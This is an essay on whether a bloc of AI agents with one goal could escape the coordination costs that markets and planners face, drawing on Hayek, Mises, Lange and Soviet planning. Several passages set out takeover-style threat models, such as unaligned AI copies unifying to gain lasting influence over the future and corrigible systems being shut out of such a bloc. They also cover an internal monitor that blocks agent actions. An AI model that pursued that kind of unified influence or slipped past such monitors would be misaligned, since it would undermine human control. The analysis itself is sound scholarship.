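# Dispersed knowledge and central coordination in a bloc of AI agents with one goal

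## Two kinds of coordination cost, and which of them a shared goal removes

A goal-unified bloc, or "the bloc" for short, is a group of AI agents that all pursue the same goal. An AI agent is a program that works through a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. A bloc could arise in two ways. A developer could run many copies of one system, which would share a goal because they are identical. Or a single owner (a person, a company, a government) could use many systems, perhaps of quite different makes, that all obey that owner. The natural comparison is with market-coordinated pluralism, in which many owners with different goals coordinate through trade, contracts and prices, as households and firms do now.

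Economists have long asked a version of this question about human organisations, which is why firms do some work internally, under orders, and buy other work from other firms. Firms gain from size, but they also become harder to coordinate as they grow, partly because their members have aims of their own and partly because nobody in a large firm knows more than a small part of what goes on there. A bloc's members would have no aims of their own, but they would still be many agents in many places, each knowing different things.

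Rough versions of both arrangements already exist. In the experiment behind *automated alignment researchers*, Anthropic had nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 work on how to get good results from a strong model when only a weaker one supervises it. Each copy had its own workspace, and they shared findings through a forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the copies closed 97% of the performance gap in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a common goal, because the copies differed from the researchers in number, speed and much else. The forum is more telling, because the copies were given a way to share findings even though they were the same model working on the same problem.

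Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it is taken, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. If Anthropic could count on its agents to share its goal, it would need a monitor only for honest mistakes. The pure bloc is therefore an idealisation, useful mainly for asking which coordination costs would remain if the agents' goals did match.

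### Why unity might be an advantage

Much of the interest in blocs comes from AI safety, and especially from what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. It concerns unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of the people around it. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain lasting influence over the future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much. For example, if the unaligned AI could get rich by founding companies, people with equally able AI that does as they intend could found companies too. Christiano regards the assumption more as a condition that safety research should try to make true than as an established fact.

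A bloc of AI copies with one goal strains the assumption that people can match an unaligned AI by adopting its strategies. Suppose a thousand copies of an unaligned system can work together far more easily than a thousand people's separate AI systems can, because the copies have nothing to bargain over. The people can adopt most of the copies' strategies, and they could hand everything to one owner, but they can't match the copies' unity while keeping their own separate aims. Wei Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) raises a related worry. It suggests that AI systems with different goals might unify by merging their utility functions, the numerical scores by which they rank outcomes. A system that lets a human shut it down or alter it could seemingly not merge with a system that doesn't, so the feature that keeps an AI under human control might also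 keep it out of the bloc.

All this depends on unity being very valuable. Carl Shulman made an early case that it is in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which considers software that mimics a human brain closely enough to do almost any mental work, and groups of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. An owner could save an emulation's state at its moment of peak alertness, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour or so. Copies would also share motives. Testers could examine one saved mind exhaustively, know the loyalties of every copy that started from it, and delete each copy before experience changed its values. Such copies could act together even where no law enforced their agreements. In a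 competitive market, where wages fall towards the cost of the hardware, a modest edge would be enough for them to outbid everyone else. Shulman made the argument for intelligent software in general in a January 2010 seminar talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

A fair part of that gain comes from the copies' willingness to be deleted and has little to do with coordination. The part that does concern coordination has a drawback, because a copy that goes back to last month's saved state keeps last month's loyalties but loses whatever it has learned since. Shulman's partial answer is to save a new state after the copy has picked up the information it needs. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Shulman On Superorgs* that innovation may suffer badly if every worker is a brief copy of one central mind. Copies that adapt to different tasks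 may have no easy way to merge again, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, later conceded the trade-off for emulated brains but thought that copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work) could each specialise and probably keep their common values. Dai does not explain how they would keep them.

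Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a more general version of the point. Human organisations lose much of what they gain from scale to bureaucracy and self-serving employees. The parts of an AI system need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole, so Bostrom argues that the system could avoid "a sizeable chunk" of these inefficiencies. Loyal parts would also make secrets easier to keep, because there would be no disgruntled staff for a rival to hire away or bribe.

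Dai's version is the boldest. Many industries reward size, because a large producer spreads its fixed costs over more units and a network is worth more as more people join it. Companies nonetheless grow to a certain size and stop, since the costs of coordinating people rise faster than the number of people. Now staff the company with AIs that all do what its chief executive intends. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai lists what would disappear:

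- principal-agent problems, which arise when someone who acts on another's behalf has reasons to do something else;
- the monitoring and auditing that employers pay for on that account;
- trades that fall through because one side hides what it knows, as in the "market for lemons", where buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer a low price for all of them and the owners of good cars keep them;
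- costly signalling, the effort that people spend on proving themselves able or loyal;
- suboptimal Nash equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing course alone although everyone would gain if all changed together;
- the office politics of *Moral Mazes*, Robert Jackall's study of corporate managers.

On efficiency grounds alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything. Some countries might notice this, put all their productive resources under a single AGI, and out-compete countries that do not.

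Dai writes that the AI-staffed company would shed "almost all" of its internal coordination costs, and explains in a parenthesis that these are the costs that differences in values cause. Dai offers no measurement to show that such differences account for almost all of a company's coordination costs. The rise in these costs with headcount doesn't settle the matter either, because the number of pairs who may need to deal with one another grows the same way for copies as for people, from 45 pairs among ten to 4,950 among a hundred. At the same headcount, copies would have lower coordination costs only if each pair's dealings cost less.

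### Prices, plans and a chain of bakeries

To see what a shared goal would remove and what it would leave, it helps to be clear about what prices and plans do.

Suppose a drought cuts the supply of milk and butter becomes more expensive. Bakers who have never heard of the drought buy less butter, and those who can most easily use oil instead switch first, because they lose the least by switching. Nobody has to find out which bakers those are. Besides paying the seller, a price is a single number that lets people adjust to facts they don't know.

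Central planning is the attempt to reach the same result by instruction. The centre, the part of an organisation that collects reports and issues decisions for the rest, asks every baker how much butter the bakery uses and how well it could manage with oil. It then works out the best division and sends each baker a ration. Soviet planners ran most of an economy this way, and the head office of an ordinary company does something similar on a small scale. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no such office could gather what it would need to know, because the relevant facts are dispersed knowledge, spread across many places with no one holding them all.

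Incentive costs are coordination costs that arise because people or agents want different things. In a chain of forty bakeries with a central kitchen, for example, a branch manager who expects to sell 250 rolls orders 300, because the kitchen cuts everyone's order when flour is short and she assumes the other managers pad theirs. A cashier gives his friends free coffee. Two managers spend a week arguing over who gets to supply a new hospital. To limit such behaviour, head office pays for inspectors, stock counts and a bonus scheme drafted by a lawyer.

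The same manager also knows that the 7.40 train will not run until June. She hasn't reported it because she doesn't know that anyone would care. The kitchen has an oven that is about to fail. If someone put the two facts together, the chain could schedule the repair for the early shift and lose almost nothing. Someone would first have to learn that both facts exist, get them to the same place in time, interpret them (a "slow week" at the station would be a busy one at the seaside branch) and then work out a new baking and delivery plan for forty shops. The costs of finding, sending, interpreting and computing with dispersed knowledge are called knowledge costs, and they remain even when everyone wants the same thing.

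If copies of one AI agent do every job, and their only goal is the profit of the whole chain, the station branch orders 250 rolls. The chain no longer needs inspectors, and whichever branch can serve the hospital best does so. But the copy at the station is still the only one that knows the 7.40 train isn't running.

Some costs are of both kinds. A stock count catches theft as well as honest miscounts. A weekly sales report lets head office check up on a manager and helps the kitchen decide how much to bake. With a shared goal, the chain could drop the receipts and signatures, but it would still need the numbers. So a company's accounts don't show how its costs divide between the two kinds. To find out, one has to ask how much of each cost would remain if everybody wanted the same thing. Many incentive costs also arise only when people know different things. The station manager can pad her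 order only because head office can't see how many rolls she is likely to sell. Better communication would therefore reduce both kinds of cost, whereas a shared goal reduces only incentive costs.

A bloc that obeys a single owner has a further knowledge cost at the top. Hart and Moore's *On the Design of Hierarchies* (1999) models a firm whose owners have the last word on every decision but limited time or capacity to use it, so they have to delegate. The same would hold for an owner of perfectly obedient AI agents, whose obedience is of little use when they face a choice the owner has never thought about.

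### Shah's objection and Dai's answer

Soon after Dai's post appeared, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew this distinction in a comment on it. He found the argument "quite compelling" for human-level AGI systems that do what their overseers intend, but noted that issues due to information asymmetry would remain even without principal-agent problems.

Dai answered that economists use "asymmetric information" more narrowly, to mean that people with different values often can't get honest answers from one another. The example was a monopolist. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a loaf costs 2 to make and two buyers value it at 5 and 9. The seller earns more by selling one loaf at just under 9 than two at just under 5, so the first buyer goes without, even though the loaf is worth more to that buyer than it costs to make. A seller who knew both valuations could charge each buyer slightly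 less than their own and sell both loaves. But the seller can't find out by asking, because both buyers would name a low figure. Copies of one AGI could ask each other and believe the reply. If Shah meant instead that different copies may have different information and that sharing it takes effort, that seemed to Dai "a much smaller cost".

Shah did mean that, and wasn't sure it was smaller. When he worked in large companies, his trouble was that the company's plan, so far as there was one, was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. He suggested that this might be the efficient way to run a large organisation even with perfectly aligned workers, since explaining the whole plan to everybody might not be worth the effort. He thought of calling these costs "communication costs" but noted that some would come from parts with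 different competencies. Dai proposed "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences", which accurately describes knowledge costs.

Dai argued that a company of aligned workers could run its divisions much like separate firms. He moved the discussion on by citing Hanson's list of the ways in which firms are inefficient, nearly all of which seemed to come from differences in values. Shah replied that he was now more convinced that principal-agent issues were the significantly larger ones. The support on both sides is thin. Shah had his own experience of a few employers. Hanson's list shows that there are many kinds of incentive problem, but together they can still matter less than one large problem missing from the list. Both men were also thinking of companies at their present size. If incentive costs are what stops companies growing, a bloc without those costs would grow well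 past that size, and Dai's claim concerns a bloc as large as a whole economy. A cost that is minor in a chain of forty bakeries may not be minor there.

Dai had doubts too, for two reasons. Many intellectuals once expected on theoretical grounds that central planning would outperform markets, and Dai saw this as a cautionary tale for anyone making predictions of this sort, Dai included. The other reason was Hanson's remark, in a reply to Shulman, that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", since many other factors influence coordination. Dai had looked for a place where Hanson listed those factors and hadn't found one, and had asked Hanson but got no answer.

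## The socialist calculation debate, argument by argument

Dai treats faith in central planning as a cautionary tale. Its best-known critics made their case in the socialist calculation debate. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) date the debate from 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not work out the best use of its resources. Socialist economists answered in the 1930s with a new kind of plan, and Hayek criticised them in essays of 1935, 1940 and 1945.

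The participants in the debate were all arguing about societies of people with their own wants and careers. To see what their arguments imply for a bloc, we can suppose that every official, manager and worker in the planned economy wants exactly the same thing, and ask how much of each argument still holds. Mises and Hayek made similar suppositions, usually in a sentence or two, to show that selfishness was not the underlying problem.

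### Mises and the railway

Mises's essay appears in English in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), which Hayek edited. The essay is mainly about goods such as iron, coal and machinery, which people want only for making other things. Mises thought that a socialist state could judge consumer goods well enough, since nobody needs a calculation to see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800.

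The difficulty comes in choosing how to make the wine, or whether to build a railway. A new line lets people move some goods more cheaply, but it uses up labour, iron and coal that could have gone elsewhere. In a market economy each of these has a money price, so the builder can add up the costs and compare them with the savings. A state that owns all the iron and coal never sells them, so they have no price, and the planners have only a list of tonnes and hours that they cannot add together. They can still order the railway, but they can't tell whether it was worth building. Mises predicted that in such an economy "the wheels will turn, but will run to no effect." In theory he made an exception for an economy in which nothing ever changes, since it could keep copying the proportions it had inherited from the market.

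Mises then imagined that every citizen works as hard for the community as people do under competition, and concluded that the planners would still have no way to measure results. He seems right that they need a common unit, since a bloc with one goal also has to compare iron with labour. He is less convincing when he says that the unit must come from trade between owners. He considered letting a state coal syndicate sell coal to a state iron syndicate, and replied that no price could form unless each syndicate owned its means of production, but he hardly explained why. Perhaps he thought that managers who keep no profits and bear no losses have no reason to bargain carefully. If so, the objection does not apply to copies with a shared goal, which could tell one another what they expected a tonne of coal to be worth in each place.

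Mises also conceded that planners might be able to value any means of production by working out how its loss would affect the satisfaction of needs. But he argued that they could not turn that value into a money price, which they needed because people only rank their wants and do not measure them. This concession matters more for a bloc than it did for socialism, because a bloc's shared goal can supply the missing unit. If the agents in a chain of bakeries all want the highest profit for the whole chain, a sack of flour is worth the amount by which profit would fall without it. Economists call this a shadow price, the gain to the shared goal from one more unit of a scarce resource, and it can be used as a price whether or not anyone owns or sells the resource. A bloc that obeys an owner with several vague aims has no such unit and faces Mises's difficulty in full. Even a bloc that has one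 must still work out the shadow price of every resource it uses.

Mises's argument about initiative, by contrast, rests entirely on differing goals. The manager of a state factory has no property to pay for its losses, so the state will not let him make large decisions alone, and committees rarely try anything bold. Mises thought that merchants have drive because the firm's interests are their own, and the same is true of a bloc's interests for every member.

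### Lange's planning board

By the mid-1930s the leading socialist economists had conceded that a planned economy needs prices. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, recalls that the Polish economist Oskar Lange promised Mises a statue in the marble halls of the future planning board. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) and a continuation the next year, Lange proposed what Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes as market socialism, in which the government owns the major industries and a central board sets prices. Abba Lerner defended similar ideas.

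Hayek (1940), in *Socialist Calculation III*, describes how the scheme would work. Consumers spend their incomes as they like and workers choose their jobs. The board publishes a list of prices for the other means of production, from steel to machine tools, and the managers of state firms must treat those prices as fixed. They must produce at the lowest average cost and expand output until marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price. The board then adjusts its prices in response to surpluses and shortages.

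Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the board prices steel at 100 a tonne. The mills make every tonne that costs them less than 100, which comes to 8 million tonnes. The factories order every tonne that is worth more than 100 to them, which comes to 10 million. The board sees the shortage and raises the price to 110, at which the mills make 8.5 million and the factories order 9 million. The two amounts are equal at about 115. The board can find this price without learning how the mills make steel or what the factories do with it. Lange thought the board could start with random prices and still arrive at the right ones.

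It is less clear why managers would obey the two rules. Hayek raised this objection in 1935, when he knew such schemes only from conversation. A manager with no property of his own may lose his job if a venture fails and cannot gain much if it succeeds, so he will avoid risks worth taking. The board cannot easily tell a bad manager from an unlucky one. The British socialist economist H. D. Dickinson, whose scheme was much the same as Lange's, hoped that bonuses would solve the problem. Hayek replied in 1940 that the board would have to audit what each manager might have done as well as what he did, so managers would care more about being able to justify a decision than about whether it turned out well.

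If the managers were copies of one AI agent, they would follow Lange's two rules whenever doing so served the shared goal. None of them would misreport a cost or turn down a good gamble to protect a career. When they disagreed about the future because they had seen different things, they could show each other the evidence. Lange designed his scheme for people, but a bloc closely resembles its arrangement of a board that posts prices and units that respond to them honestly.

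Hayek's other objections to the scheme do not depend on managers' motives. The board can change a price only after managers have reported and somebody has checked the reports and resolved any contradictions, and it must then notify everyone. Copies would need less checking, although honest reports can also contradict each other. The board would also have to set one price for a whole class of goods, so a local or temporary shortage would not show up in any price, and nobody could justify paying extra to relieve it. Many things, such as ships, buildings and heavy machinery, are one-off orders. To price them, the board would have to go through the estimates of every possible builder and buyer, and would then be doing the managers' work for them.

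### The tin example

Hayek's 1945 essay contains his best-known example of a price at work. It resembles the butter shortage but follows the effects through the whole economy:

1. Somewhere a new use for tin turns up, or a source of supply disappears. For Hayek it is important that it makes no difference which.
2. The few people who know about it directly act on it. They move tin to the new use, or go looking for tin elsewhere, and its price rises.
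3. Other users of tin see the higher price. Those who can do without some of it use less or turn to a substitute.
4. The extra demand makes the substitute scarcer, so its users turn to substitutes for the substitute. The makers of things that contain tin adjust as well.
5. In the end tens of thousands of people have economised on tin without an order from anyone, and hardly any of them know why.

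Besides informing people that tin has become scarcer, a higher price gives them a reason to use less of it, since doing so saves them money. Hayek says that part of the problem is how to get people to do the desirable thing without telling them what to do. A copy that shared the bloc's goal would use less tin as soon as it learned that the bloc had a better use for it, even if it didn't have to pay. So the bloc doesn't need prices as an incentive, but its copies still need the information that prices carry.

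Hayek also considered a "single controlling mind" that knew everything about a small economy. He argued that even this mind would not go back through every connection between ends and means each time something changed. It would give each scarce resource a number representing its importance to the whole, and use those numbers to adjust quantities. Prices would therefore be useful even to a planner with no one to disagree with. This example doesn't explain how a bloc would find those prices, because Hayek's single mind already has all the data, whereas the price in the tin market comes from the dealings of people who each know a little.

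### What Hayek meant by knowledge

Hayek's argument that a centre cannot know enough combines several claims, and a shared goal affects them differently. In 1935 he emphasized volume. Two machines of the same make differ in wear and location, so a planner who wanted to match the market's efficiency would have to treat almost every machine and every batch of goods as a separate product. Hayek estimated that the unknowns in an advanced economy would number "at least in the hundreds of thousands", with as many equations to solve repeatedly, and thought that solving them once would take longer than a lifetime. Computers now routinely do calculations of that size, at least when the equations are simple. Collecting the data is still a large job. Agents with a shared goal would report it more honestly, but they would have just as much to report.

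The same essay discusses the case in the debate that is closest to a bloc. Maurice Dobb, a British Marxist economist, had suggested that planning would work if the state gave up on letting consumers choose. Hayek agreed that a dictator who ranks everyone's needs himself avoids the "impossible task" of combining many people's preferences into one scale, but he thought little else would change. The weather would still change, people would fall ill, machines would break and mines would run out, and the dictator would have to revise his plans after each surprise. A bloc resembles this dictator with a perfectly loyal staff. It doesn't have to reconcile its members' preferences, but if its goal is to serve many people, it must still find out what they want.

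By 1945 Hayek was writing less about the amount of knowledge than about its kind. His examples are a shipper who fills the half-empty holds of tramp steamers, an estate agent who knows of passing opportunities, and a trader who profits from local differences in price. Their knowledge cannot reach a planner as statistics, because statistics have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters. Hayek adds that others can benefit from such knowledge only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates. People may want payment for cooperating, and the shipper will not tell a competitor about an empty hold for free. An AI copy would tell the rest of the bloc without payment, if it realised that they could use the information and if there was time.

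Tacit knowledge, which its holder can use but cannot readily put into words or data, is harder to share. Hayek did not use the term in these essays, but in 1935 he described an engineer's "technique of thought", the ability to find a new solution quickly when circumstances change. A planner cannot collect these solutions in advance because the engineer has not thought of them yet. This would be true even if the engineer shared the planner's goals. Copies of one AI have an advantage, because the copy at the centre starts out with the same skills as the copy at the factory. A bloc of different systems that obey one owner would not have this advantage, and it does not cover what a copy has learned on the job.

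Another argument concerns the speed of change. Hayek wrote in 1945 that economic problems arise only because things change, and that a plan that never needed revising would be fairly easy to draw up. Goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, as when one supplier steps in for another that has failed to deliver. In 1940 he had compared Lange's economy to an attacking army in which no soldier may move without a special order specifying the exact distance. A bloc would lose no time to bargaining or checking for lies, but messages would still take time to travel to the centre and back.

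The most far-reaching claim is that competition produces knowledge that did not exist before. In 1940 Hayek granted, for the sake of argument, that socialist managers would be as able and as keen to cut costs as the average capitalist. But he argued that nobody knows the cheapest method in advance. Somebody has to discover it, sometimes almost daily, and often that person is an outsider rather than the one running the existing plant. In a market, the outsider can set up at her own risk and undercut the others. Under Lange's board, she would have to persuade officials that her method was cheaper before she could show it. According to Israel Kirzner, his fellow economist Don Lavoie argued that Mises and Hayek had thought of the market as a process of discovery from the start.

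This claim depends less on differing goals than it may seem to. The outsider and the officials might both want the cheapest method but disagree about which one it is. In a market, she can go ahead without their permission. Market competition also threatens firms that do not keep up, but a bloc would not need that threat, since its members would want to improve anyway. Whether a bloc could let its members try things as freely as a market does is a separate question about how to organise it.

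The table gives a verdict on each argument for a bloc.

| Argument against planning | Effect of a shared goal | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Managers without property lack initiative and avoid risks | Removed | Honest mistakes about which risks to take |
| Planners cannot combine everyone's wants into one scale | Removed inside the bloc | Finding out what outsiders want, if the goal is to serve them |
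| Capital goods need a common unit of value | Untouched | The full need for such a unit |
| Only private owners can supply that unit | Weakened | Working out shadow prices for every resource |
| There is too much data | Untouched | Collecting and processing it, which computers make easier |
| Knowledge of time and place stays with the person on the spot | Weakened | Knowing what to send, to whom and in time |
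| Much skill is tacit | Untouched | All of it, except what copies share from the start |
| Conditions change faster than a centre can react | Weakened | Delays in sending, interpreting and deciding |
| Competition discovers new methods | Weakened | The need for many independent trials |

These verdicts don't show how much inefficiency each problem causes. If most of the inefficiency of planned economies came from managers' motives, two rows of the table would cover most of it, and a bloc would be much better placed than the Soviet Union was.

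### The Soviet record

Boettke and colleagues write that the collapse of communism in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe discredited central planning for over a generation. Mises, writing in 1920, had declined to use Russia as evidence because he saw only destruction there. By 1935 Hayek was willing to use it. He expected production to continue under planning, but with lower output than a market would have achieved with the same resources, some industries overbuilt, and modern machinery in places where it did not pay. A first-rate tractor factory, for example, is a waste if the labour that the tractors replace costs less than the tractors do.

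Hayek noted that Soviet officials blamed nearly all their difficulties on individuals who had disobeyed orders or followed them too literally. He thought the more serious disappointments came from planning itself. So people already disagreed in 1935 about whether incentive problems or knowledge problems were to blame.

Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which draws on interviews with people who had worked in Soviet industry and left the country, describes managers who asked for more materials than they needed. They also understated what their factories could produce, because a factory that easily beat its target was likely to be given a higher one the next year. Where planners measured output by weight, factories had a reason to make heavy things, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained that this was making chandeliers heavier.

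On the knowledge side, the planners struggled to match supplies to uses. For each important product they drew up a balance, with the expected supply on one side and the planned uses on the other. If steel was short and they raised the steel target, the mills needed more coal, the coal mines needed more machinery, and making the machinery took more steel. The economist Herbert Levine found in a 1959 study of Soviet industrial supply planning that officials seldom worked out all of these further changes. They tended instead to lower the official figures for how much material factories needed, and to let low-priority users go short. Factories employed "pushers", who travelled to suppliers to try to get promised deliveries.

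Most of these cases involve both kinds of problem. The chandelier makers exploited a bad target, but the planners had set it in tonnes because they had no convenient way to specify which lamps people would want. The balances failed partly because there were too many connections to follow and partly because managers had supplied false figures. Hoarding is ambiguous too, because a loyal manager will also keep spare steel if deliveries are unreliable, although she will be open about it. To separate the two problems, we would need to know how much honest managers would have hoarded, and there was no Soviet economy with honest managers to compare.

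Fear and politics also make the Soviet record hard to interpret. A manager who might go to prison for missing a target has unusually strong reasons to lie. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) points out that a failure to compute the right allocation did not cause the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He says that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible. The famine is therefore evidence about what a powerful centre may want, but hardly any evidence about what it can know. Soviet planners also worked for decades with paper and simple calculating machines. The Soviet record is good evidence against giving such a system to people with differing goals, but it cannot establish how a bloc of agents with one goal would do, because nobody can separate the losses caused by bad incentives from the rest.

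### The debate since 2023

AI has revived the argument because an AI planner might be able to read far more than any ministry could. In a 2023 article mostly about other dangers, including the concentration of information in a few AI companies, Acemoglu calls the idea that AI could make central planning work a superficial reply to Hayek. He worries about the power such a planner would hold, and he argues that Hayek was concerned with adapting to change and creating new information as well as processing existing information. He also infers from Hayek's remark about knowledge that "cannot enter into statistics" that even a very powerful language model could not handle dispersed information. That inference is too quick, because Hayek's reason was that statistics lump different things together, and a system that reads every delivery note and complaint can keep them separate.

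A reply to Acemoglu on a University at Buffalo site raises a problem that Hayek did not have to consider. A planning AI would have to predict an economy full of other AIs, each trying to predict all the others, and the writer considers this impossible. The problem is much smaller within a bloc, whose members can tell each other their plans and expect to be believed, but it remains in the bloc's dealings with everyone else.

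In a personal working note, *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, Minton defends the strongest version of the discovery claim, that much economic knowledge does not exist until people trade with something at stake. A planner that replaced the trading would therefore destroy its own source of information. Minton offers little evidence for this and concedes that the appeal to tacit knowledge may be a "god of the gaps", an argument that covers less each time software learns a skill people had thought impossible to write down. The note also attributes Soviet failures to lying and the gaming of targets as much as to limits on computing, again without figures.

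Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, come closest to siding with the planners. They model a firm with a head office and two local managers, and assume that each manager's local knowledge can belong only to her. The firm then does better if the managers also own the shops. They present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument, but the gain comes from bargaining power. A manager who owns the shop puts more effort into learning the neighbourhood's tastes because she could fall back on the shop if negotiations with head office broke down. A manager who shared the firm's goal would make the effort anyway, so this incentive argument for local control would not apply to a bloc. Even in a bloc, Hayek's shipper would know about the empty hold before the centre did, unless AI turns much of this local knowledge into data that a centre can copy, as Brynjolfsson and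 Hitzig expect.

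## Bringing the knowledge to one decision-maker

Suppose the copies that run the chain of forty bakeries want to make every decision at the central kitchen. The copy at the station branch first has to record that the 7.40 train isn't running. The record then has to reach the kitchen while it still matters, in words that mean the same there as at the station. Then the kitchen has to work out a plan that accounts for this fact and thousands of others. AI makes all of these steps easier, but some much more than others.

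### Recording what the branches know

Companies were moving decisions to the centre long before AI agents existed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain whose head office in the 1980s ran an expert system, a program that applies rules written by experienced people. The program used live forecasts of customer numbers to schedule dough mixing and baking, choose which varieties to emphasise, and call for extra staff or free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said that the company had taken decisions out of the stores and that a manager's job was to carry out the plan. Walmart did much the same with thousands of products. It began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its computers were generating replenishment orders for each store.

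These systems relied on facts that fit into columns, such as sales, stocks and hours. AI can make usable records from much more. A language model can read complaints and repair notes, a camera with image recognition can count the people in a queue, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to software that has learned skilled workers' habits from transcripts of their work. They suggest, as an illustration and without measurements, that Walmart's central data systems may now hold more information than a local shopkeeper has about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream.

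Most of what a human manager notices leaves no trace unless she writes it down, whereas an AI agent that works in text leaves a log of what it read and did. The bloc could keep every log, and because its members share one goal, none would have a reason to doctor one. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, Cosma Shalizi (2012) notes that planners can tolerate honest errors that don't lean in one direction, because the plan will still do well on average, but he sees no good mathematical remedy for lies.

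Even honest records can need a lot of cleaning. In *Optimizing things in the USSR*, Said (2016) cites a 1973 book on Soviet planning in which a researcher complained that cleaning data took 90% of his time and left 10% for modelling. Some of that work comes from people using the same word for different things, which copies of one system would do less often. The rest comes from the number of different goods, which also worried Hayek. The economist Alec Nove, whom Shalizi quotes, counted 12 million products in the Soviet Union of 1983, down to types of ball bearing and sizes of brown shoe. Even that list doesn't separate a winter coat in Smolensk from the same coat in Moscow, and a plan that ignores this difference leaves out the cost of transporting coats.

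Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that AI may do badly in rare situations, because it has few examples to learn from, although they expect this weakness to shrink. But central records help with rare events. If each bakery meets a certain oven fault once in forty years, a chain of forty will meet it about once a year, and the kitchen can learn from all the cases. Records don't help with things that haven't happened. The station branch sold no rye bread last month, but it doesn't stock any, so somebody would have to put it on the shelf to find out whether commuters would buy it.

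### Sending it, and merging what copies learn

A central office needs fewer channels than a network in which every branch talks to every other. With n branches, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count n links to the centre against n(n − 1) links between branches, so forty bakeries need 40 links instead of 1,560. People at the centre must then read forty streams of reports, and for a long time this was the main bottleneck because people read slowly.

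AI models read far more at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the limit for 2025 models at 200,000 to a million tokens (word fragments), or a few hundred to a couple of thousand pages. That would be plenty for forty bakeries but not enough for the 30,000 or so agents at work on Anthropic's internal platform. If each agent filed a single page, the reports would total about fifteen times what the largest of those models could read at once.

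One way around the limit is a shared memory that every copy can add to and search. No single agent then has to read everything, but whoever searches must know what to look for. A copy planning the oven repair will find the note about the 7.40 train if it asks which branches expect a quiet morning, but not if it asks only about ovens. An AI agent can run hundreds of searches for each decision, so it will miss less than a person would.

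Copies don't need to send one another anything they knew before they separated. A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these can be copied like any other large file. Copying them can pass on skills that a person would take years to teach. But deployed models generally keep their weights fixed while they work. What a copy learns on the job goes into the text it is working with or into notes, and other copies have to read it, just as they would have to read a stranger's report.

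A bloc could instead let each copy's weights change as it works and then combine the results. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay on an online forum, claims that AI minds will be able to "fork and merge". An AI that had mastered contract law would send the relevant weights to the others, giving them years of experience in milliseconds. On this view, prices and contracts exist because people can't share knowledge this way, and AIs that could would need them no more than the two halves of a brain do.

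One commenter on the essay pointed out that copies whose weights had changed in different ways might no longer be compatible. The bloc could then clone whichever copy had learned something important, but it couldn't take a skill from one copy and add it to another. Another commenter noted that copying text between agents works only until the receiver's input is full. A third compared the idea to software, where programmers do reuse each other's code, but fitting it into a new program takes a lot of work and can introduce bugs.

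Some evidence suggests that separately trained networks can be merged by averaging their weights. McMahan and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own set of examples. Their average did better on the full set of examples than either network alone when both had started from the same random weights, but did poorly when they had started from different ones. This is encouraging for a bloc of copies, which do start alike. However, training took many more rounds of averaging when each participant had examples of only two of the ten digits, and the experiences of agents with different jobs differ much more than that. The networks were also tiny by present standards. These results are far from showing that a language model could absorb what one copy learned in a year of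 baking and another in a year of law.

In the Anthropic experiment with nine copies of Claude, the copies shared their findings by writing them on a forum. So copies of a current system can start with the same knowledge, but can share what they learn afterwards only about as fully as they can describe it. Directly merging what agents learn on separate jobs is still mostly a proposal.

How much this matters depends on how much each copy has to learn on the job. In the discussion under the essay, its writer argued that this is usually little. Most people become competent in a new job within six months to three years, and part of that time goes on general skills that an AI would already have. The rest goes mainly on learning who the colleagues and customers are and what they want. A commenter replied that important new contexts will probably keep appearing at least as fast as a single model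 can learn them. Neither supported the claim with figures. The first view seems right about what a newcomer has to learn about a bakery, most of which would fit into a long memo. It is less convincing about facts like the cancelled train, which change daily, so copies would have to keep learning them.

### The fully automated firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the optimistic case in *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines AI systems that can do almost anything a person can, and a version of Google staffed only by them. At present the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, learns about the company through summaries and meetings. In Patel's version, copies of an AI Sundar replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and handle every negotiation.

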